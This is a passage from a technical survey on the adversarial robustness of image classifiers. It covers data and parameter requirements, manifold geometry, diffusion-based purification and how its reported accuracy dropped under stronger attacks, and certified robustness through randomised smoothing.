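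The difficulty does not seem to come from the architecture. Prach and Lampert built one network that reached either 93.2% accuracy with no certified robustness or 76.8% accuracy with 61.7% certified accuracy, depending only on which loss function it was trained with. Longer training helped much less than more data did. Each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy by about the same amount.

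One suggested explanation is that the distance from a test picture to its nearest training picture shrinks slowly as the training set grows. For n training pictures on a d-dimensional manifold, this distance should shrink like n^(−1/d). While log n is much smaller than d, n^(−1/d) is close to 1 − (log n)/d, a straight line in log n. The distances in CIFAR-10 fit d ≈ 28, and with that value it would take 10^31 pictures to bring the nearest neighbour within a distance of about 1. A nearest-neighbour classifier will therefore not solve the problem in practice.

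### A robust rule can be too complex for the network

Even with unlimited data, a network needs enough parameters to represent a robust rule. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li and colleagues show how many parameters this can require, using nearly the same construction as Prach and Lampert. They place points on a flat grid with K points along each of D − 1 axes, then shift each point slightly up or down according to its label. A flat boundary separates the two classes perfectly, but an attacker can push every point back onto the grid. A robust network must therefore give each grid point the label of the point that was shifted from it, and these labels can follow any pattern.

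A network with W parameters can produce every labelling of at most about W² points, ignoring logarithms. Different labellings might need differently connected networks, so Li and colleagues embed all networks with M parameters in one network with about M³ parameters. This network can produce every labelling of at most about M⁶ points. The grid has K^(D−1) points, so M must be at least about K^((D−1)/6). Allowing a small robust error changes only the constants.

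In this proof, K is about 1 divided by the distance between the classes. For CIFAR-10's separation of 0.212 and D = 3,072, the bound exceeds 10^300 parameters. If the data lie on a d-dimensional manifold, the lower bound becomes

(s·√(D/d))^(−d/2),

up to a constant, where s is the separation. This grows exponentially with d when s·√(D/d) is a fixed number below 1. For CIFAR-10, with d = 26, that number is about 2.3, so the bound falls below a single parameter and places no constraint on the network. The theorem establishes that robust classification can be exponentially hard in the intrinsic dimension, but not that it is for these pictures.

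The smaller robust networks that Li and colleagues construct for data on a manifold also have a limited guarantee, because the result's definition of robust error counts only perturbations that stay on the manifold, and most attacks seem to leave it.

### Balls around the training pictures

An attacker can start from any picture and so reach the whole tube of radius ε around the data manifold, but adversarial training covers only balls of radius ε around the n training pictures. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that if ε is at most the reach, the balls fill at most a share of about

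n · (ε^d / V) · (2π/(D − d))^(d/2)

of the tube, where V is the manifold's volume. For a fixed training set, this share goes to zero as the codimension D − d grows.

The balls around the training points can cover the whole manifold and still fill only a tiny share of the tube around it. If the manifold is a flat d-dimensional sheet in 3,072 dimensions, and the training points lie on a grid just fine enough for their balls to cover the sheet, the balls fill at most 0.1% of the tube for d = 2 and about 10^−20 of it for d = 20.

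This happens because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. With 3,052 normal directions, half of the tube's volume is more than 0.9997ε from the sheet. By Pythagoras's theorem, a point that far out is within ε of a training example only if the example is within about 0.02ε of the sheet's nearest point to it.

A nearest-neighbour classifier needs fewer examples than a learner that guarantees correct answers only in balls around the examples, because it extends each label farther in the directions normal to the manifold. Suppose each class fills one of two parallel sheets a distance 2 apart, and the classifier has to be correct at every point within a distance ε < 1 of either sheet. A point at height ε above the first sheet, and a distance t along it from the nearest training example, is √(ε² + t²) from that example and at least 2 − ε from the other sheet.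 The nearest-neighbour classifier is therefore correct if t is below 2√(1 − ε). A learner that guarantees correct answers only in balls of radius 1 needs t to be at most √(1 − ε²). If the sheets are d-dimensional, this learner needs at least 2^(d/2) times as many examples, or about 1,000 times as many for d = 20.

*Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) applies the idea to neural networks. It replaces the balls of fixed radius ε with Voronoi cells, each containing the points closest to one training example, so training no longer requires a choice of ε. The paper reports robustness on MNIST that was state of the art at the time and competitive results on CIFAR-10.

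The volume argument applies fully only to a learner that behaves arbitrarily outside the training balls. Networks do better, since adversarial training improves robustness on test pictures that lie outside every training ball. But an attacker needs only one misclassified point near each picture, so a network can be vulnerable even if it classifies most of the uncovered part of the tube correctly.

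### Rare errors close to every point

A classifier can also be vulnerable on the support itself, even if it almost never makes a mistake there. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to distinguish two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. A robust classifier exists because an input's distance from the center determines its class and the spheres are 0.3 apart.

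In "Adversarial Spheres", one network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million random test points, but an attack that moved points only along the sphere still found errors. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error found was 0.18, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues explain this by showing that no arrangement of the errors can keep them far from most points. On a sphere of radius 1 in D dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√D, so almost all of the sphere lies near the equator, whichever point one picks as the pole. Among error regions with the same probability, a cap around a pole is the farthest from the other points on average. If the cap has probability μ, its edge is about q/√D above the equator, where q is the value that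 a standard Gaussian exceeds with probability μ.

For D = 500 and an error rate of 1%, q is 2.33 and the average distance to an error is at most about 0.10. Lowering the error rate by a factor of 100,000, to one in ten million, raises q to 5.2 and this limit to only about 0.23.

A simpler network shows how such rare errors arise. It labels a point as belonging to the inner sphere if

α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² < 1,

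where the z values are the point's coordinates after a rotation. The network is perfect only if every α lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 values were outside this range, yet 20 million random points revealed no errors. A random point has its length spread over all the coordinates, so only the average of the α values matters. An attacker can move the point towards a single coordinate whose α is wrong. With unlimited training data, the same network learned a perfect boundary.

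Low intrinsic dimension weakens this obstacle. The spheres have dimension 499 and codimension 1, whereas under the manifold hypothesis images have low dimension and high codimension. On a 20-dimensional sphere, an error rate of 1% would allow an average distance to the nearest error of about 0.5 instead of 0.10. In the experiments, the attack found no errors when D was below 100.

Gilmer and colleagues also found that the limit doesn't explain the weakness of MNIST classifiers. They constructed an error region that contains 1% of the digits but lies an average distance of 6.6 from a digit. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was only 1.3, so the network could in principle be much more robust without making fewer ordinary errors.

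### How robust are current classifiers?

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the 186 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests classifiers with AutoAttack. In July 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 model kept 75.3% accuracy when the attack could change each colour value by up to 8/255. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255, the 30 listed models averaged 46.7% under attack and 73.1% on unaltered pictures. Some ImageNet models do considerably better, such as the one that kept 61.4% in the tests by Reznik and colleagues described earlier. The newest models in the analysis date from 2024.

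Part of the gap in accuracy on unperturbed inputs arises because robust models are compared with larger or newer ordinary models. Bunzel compared them with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture and found that the robust models' accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. This gap has shrunk over the years, which fits Yang and colleagues' view that it comes from training methods.

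Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 has come from extra data, most of which now consists of images generated by diffusion models. Prach and Lampert cite a 1-Lipschitz network that reached 78.1% certified accuracy at radius 36/255 with a million generated images. Generated images also account for 8.5 percentage points of the certified accuracy of the more recent LipNeXt, by the figures given earlier. In Prach and Lampert's own experiments, the gains from generated images eventually diminished for a 1-Lipschitz network of fixed size.

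The extra pictures must produce these gains by helping the network generalise between the training balls, because the balls still cover almost none of the tube. Going from 50,000 pictures to about a million multiplies the number of balls by only 20, which leaves a share like 10^−20 negligible.

The source of the useful information in generated pictures is less clear. A diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 pictures can add only its architecture's built-in assumptions about how pictures vary. The 78.1% result also relied on a second model, trained on 940 million images, to filter the generated pictures, so some of the gain may come from real photographs outside CIFAR-10.

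## Can an input be moved back to the manifold before it is classified?

A classifier that is smooth on the data manifold can still be steep just off it, but this does no harm if the classifier never receives an off-manifold input. Replacing each input with the nearest point on the manifold before classifying it would ensure this. In the plane example, the score x + 100z misclassifies (1, −0.011) but correctly classifies the nearest data point, (1, 0). Projecting first turns the score into x over the whole plane, so its ambient Lipschitz constant drops from about 100 to 1.

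### How much smoothness survives projection?

On a curved manifold, the point nearest to an input can move further than the input does. For example, a point at distance r inside a circle of radius 1 lies on a smaller concentric circle of radius 1 − r. If it moves a short distance s around the smaller circle, its nearest point on the outer circle moves s/(1 − r).

Federer (1959), in *Curvature Measures*, proved that no set with the same reach does worse. Let π(x) be the point of M nearest to x. If x and y are both within r of M, and r is less than the reach τ, then

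‖π(x) − π(y)‖ ≤ τ/(τ − r) · ‖x − y‖.

For the proof, write a for π(x) and b for π(y). Because M has reach τ, a ball of radius τ that touches M at a, on the same side as x, has no point of M inside it. This limits how far b can lie towards x's side of a:

(x − a)·(b − a) ≤ r‖a − b‖²/(2τ).

Swapping the two points gives the same limit for (y − b)·(a − b). Since a − b equals (x − y) − (x − a) + (y − b), taking the dot product of both sides with a − b gives

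‖a − b‖² ≤ ‖x − y‖·‖a − b‖ + (r/τ)·‖a − b‖²,

and dividing by ‖a − b‖ and rearranging gives the theorem.

If a classifier's score f is L-Lipschitz on the support, the projected score f(π(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most Lτ/(τ − r) in the tube of radius r. This bound is 2L for r = τ/2 and 10L for r = 0.9τ. The 2L bound is reached, for example, when the support is two parallel sheets 2τ apart and f is 0 on one and 2τL on the other. The tubes of radius τ/2 around the sheets are only τ apart, but the projected score still changes by 2τL between them, so its slope across the gap is 2L.

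A bound on the manifold Lipschitz constant gives the same result within each ball of radius r around a data point. A straight segment in the ball projects to a path along M that is at most τ/(τ − r) times as long, and f changes by at most L per unit length of that path. Projection therefore turns either kind of smoothness on the data into smoothness in the tube. M can be any closed set with positive reach, not just a single manifold. As Rataj and Zajíček (2016) note in *On the structure of sets with positive reach*, the reach is infinite exactly when the set is closed and convex, and in that case projection does not increase the Lipschitz constant.

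McShane's extension is better in theory because it keeps the Lipschitz constant at L, but projection has the advantage of working with an already trained classifier, regardless of how that classifier behaves off the data manifold.

The condition r < τ is demanding for photographs. An attack that changes each colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255 can have a Euclidean length of 1.74. To ensure that the Lipschitz constant at most doubles, the reach τ would have to be at least 3.5, and any separate pieces of the data would have to be at least 7 apart. Nobody knows whether the pieces are that far apart, and the reach can be harder to estimate than the manifold itself.

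### What projection cannot fix

Projection does not move natural images, so it does not remove on-manifold errors. An attacker can also reach these errors with an off-manifold change. The projected point is within r of the altered input, which is within r of the original, so the projected point can be up to 2r from the original. Federer's inequality lowers this bound to 4r/3 when r = τ/2. An exact projection would not have removed any of the errors the attack found on the concentric spheres.

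The larger problem is that nobody has the exact projection for photographs. A network has to learn an approximation P, and Federer's bound doesn't apply to it. If P has Lipschitz constant K, the combined score can be as steep as KL. Take the map

P(x, z) = (x + 50z, 0)

in the plane. It leaves every data point in place and always lands on the data, yet the score after projection is x + 50z, and a step of 0.021 straight down from (1, 0) still flips the answer. P has to land near the right data point, not just somewhere on the manifold.

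Training on noisy examples penalizes the term 50z, but it controls only the average error over random directions. A network can therefore remove random noise well while its output still changes steeply in a few directions that an attacker can find.

### From autoencoders to diffusion models

*Adversarial purification* is the usual name for passing an input through a generative model before classifying it. The simplest version compresses the image with an autoencoder and classifies the reconstruction, in the hope that compression discards the attack. Defense-GAN (2018) searches for the generator output closest to the input. PixelDefend (2018) uses a model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it.

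Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) say in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* that such defences usually did worse than adversarial training, and that people attribute this to the generative models. A GAN, for example, may fail to produce some kinds of image, so a picture of a missing kind has no correct point to move to.

Their own method, DiffPure, adds random noise to the input and then uses a diffusion model to remove it. When the noise is small, removing it is close to a projection. An ideal denoiser moves a noisy image by σ² times the score (the gradient of the log density), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. In the earlier example with σ = 0.01, the vertical part of the score at a height of 0.01 was −100, so the denoiser moves the point vertically by −0.01, exactly back to the axis.

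The noise is added to mask the attack. Shifting an image by 0.01 makes little difference if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction. Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. However, too much noise also erases what the picture shows.

They also bound the distance between the purified image and the clean original. The bound is lowest with no noise, when it equals the size of the attack. It therefore limits the damage purification can do, but does not show that purification brings an image closer to the original.

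According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), the DiffPure paper by Nie and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255. Nie and colleagues reported gains over adversarial training of up to 5.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7.7 on ImageNet.

### Why the first figures were too high

An attack on a purified classifier needs the gradient of the whole pipeline, including every denoising step. Computing it exactly takes a lot of memory, so early evaluations used approximations. If the approximation is poor, the attack fails and the defence looks stronger than it is. Randomness also makes evaluation harder, because the same input can give a different answer each time.

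*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) obtained better gradients by approximating the purifier with fewer denoising steps. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) then computed the gradients through the full process and corrected errors in earlier code. Its stricter score for each defence counts an image as robust only if the classifier labels every purified copy correctly, and its other score uses a majority vote over the copies.

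The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. GDMP is a diffusion purifier that uses the input to guide denoising. MimicDiffusion generates a new image from pure noise, using the input only as a guide.

| Defence | Earlier figure | Lee and Kim | Kassis and colleagues, majority vote | Kassis and colleagues, every copy right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 70.6 | 46.8 | 39.5 | 17.2 |
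| GDMP | 75.6 | 24.1 | 16.8 | 7.0 |
| MimicDiffusion | 92.7 | not tested | 25.8 | 2.7 |

*ADBM* (2024) found 45.8% for DiffPure, close to Lee and Kim's figure. The stricter score suits settings such as spam filtering, where an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. The majority vote is fairer for comparison with an ordinary classifier, which gives one answer per image. Even so, 39.5% is far below the 75.3% of the best adversarially trained model on RobustBench.

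Kassis and colleagues also tried changes that vary smoothly across neighbouring pixels, limited by a measure of visual similarity instead of a cap on each pixel. Accuracy with DiffPure or GDMP was then at most 3.1% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet, even with a majority vote. This attack lies outside the tube covered by the earlier figures, but it exposes a weakness of the whole approach, because a purifier is unlikely to remove a change that resembles natural variation.

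Their explanation is that the attack steers the purifier itself. They state this as a theorem in which the attacker adjusts the purifier's weights, which is confusing because the weights stay fixed and only the input changes. The argument does establish the problem with the learned map P, which is that the purifier is another differentiable network, and an attacker can exploit its steep directions just as they can exploit the classifier's.

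Other work also casts doubt on the idea that diffusion purifiers project inputs onto the manifold. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested them against an attacker who knows the random numbers in advance, and concluded that their robustness comes from randomness and that they cannot remove adversarial changes. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) mapped how purifiers respond to small changes and found that they seldom restore the original response and more often smooth the changes into a consistent direction.

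### Purifiers of 2025 and 2026

The newest purifiers adjust the image step by step until a diffusion model finds it plausible. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, combine two denoised versions of the image. The version from high noise, u_c, has lost most of the attack but also fine detail, while the version from low noise, u_f, keeps both. The method moves the image towards

u_c + γ(u_f − u_c).

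With γ = 1, the target is u_f. The best setting against changes of up to 8/255 was γ = 1.5, which exaggerates the difference between the two versions. At γ = 3, robust accuracy fell from 87% to 56%.

In the main test on CIFAR-10, TARO kept 88.3% accuracy with two noise levels and 88.6% with three. AAOpt, a 2025 method from the same group that uses a learned model of what attacks look like, kept 85.1%. The adversarially trained networks in the comparison kept 65% to 66%, but they date from 2020 to 2022 and are well below the current best.

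That test used an approximate slope through the purification. When Wesego and Rooshenas attacked the full process on 128 images, plain TARO with two noise levels dropped to 71.1%. A version that borrows AAOpt's model of attacks scored 87.5% and AAOpt itself scored 85.5%, a difference of two or three images. The last two figures are the highest so far for purification under an attack on the full process, and they exceed the best on RobustBench.

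TARO's reported accuracies may well fall under stronger attacks. The full-process test used AutoAttack, but Lee and Kim had found that a simpler attack, averaged over the randomness, was much stronger against DiffPure, leaving 46.8% accuracy instead of 63.6%. Wesego and Rooshenas warn that evaluations can severely overstate how well this kind of defence works. A purifier's accuracy can also depend on the type of attack. Against changes limited to a straight-line length of 0.5, plain TARO kept only 69% accuracy, compared with 82% for DiffPure in the same table. Adding a term that makes the two denoised versions agree raised TARO's accuracy.

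### Denoising with a certificate

*Randomised smoothing* also adds noise, but it gives a guarantee that needs no assumption about the manifold. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy with a base classifier, and returns the most common answer. Let p be the probability of that answer, and let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below t. Moving the input by a distance s moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by s. The worst case is a base classifier with a flat boundary perpendicular to the move, and p then falls to

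Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ).

If s < σ·Φ⁻¹(p), this stays above one half and the answer stays the same. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

Randomised smoothing gives another margin certificate. Φ⁻¹(p) acts as the margin, and its ambient Lipschitz constant as a function of the input is at most 1/σ, however steep the base classifier is. The method therefore makes the classifier smooth everywhere, not just near the data.

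An ordinary classifier does badly on very noisy images, which makes p small. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) therefore places a trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The theorem applies to the two together as the base classifier, so the guarantee holds even if the denoiser moves images to the wrong place. A bad denoiser only lowers p, which shrinks the certified radius.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser. A single denoising step that estimates the clean image directly gave better accuracy than the full sequence of steps, probably because each further step adds new noise and loses information about the original. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent for changes in any direction up to the stated straight-line length. For CIFAR-10, they also fine-tuned the classifier.

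| Dataset | Radius | *Denoised Smoothing* | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 33.0 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 14.0 | 54.3 |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | not reported | 29.5 |
| ImageNet | 3.0 | not reported | 13.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 56.0 | 79.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 41.0 | 65.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 19.0 | 35.5 |

On ImageNet at radius 1, smoothing certifies 54.3% of images, more than twice the 22.4% that LipNeXt certifies with a 1-Lipschitz network. But smoothing has an advantage in this comparison, because its classifier had extra training data and each certificate takes thousands of runs. For CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which takes about two minutes per image at their reported speed, whereas a 1-Lipschitz network needs one run. Smoothing also estimates the vote from a sample, so each certificate has a small chance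 of being wrong, which the user sets in advance.

The denoiser works much further from the data than the certified radius suggests. At σ = 0.25, the lowest noise level used, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 14. At that distance, the denoiser estimates an average of the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, rather than projecting it onto the nearest natural image. These averages look different from the photographs the classifier was trained on, so *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier on the denoiser's hardest outputs. On MNIST, this raised certified accuracy at radius 1.25 from 89.8% for the best earlier method to 92.0%.

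With 10,000 copies and a 0.1% chance of error, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 3.2 times the noise level σ. Large radii therefore need a large σ, which lowers accuracy on every image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) chooses σ separately for each input and reports strong results at both small and large radii, which a single noise level cannot give.

These certificates do not cover the attacks in the purification tests. On CIFAR-10, those attacks can reach a length of 1.74, and certified accuracy falls to 35.5% at a radius of only 1. On ImageNet, changes of up to 4/255 can have a length of 6.1, about twice the largest radius in the table.
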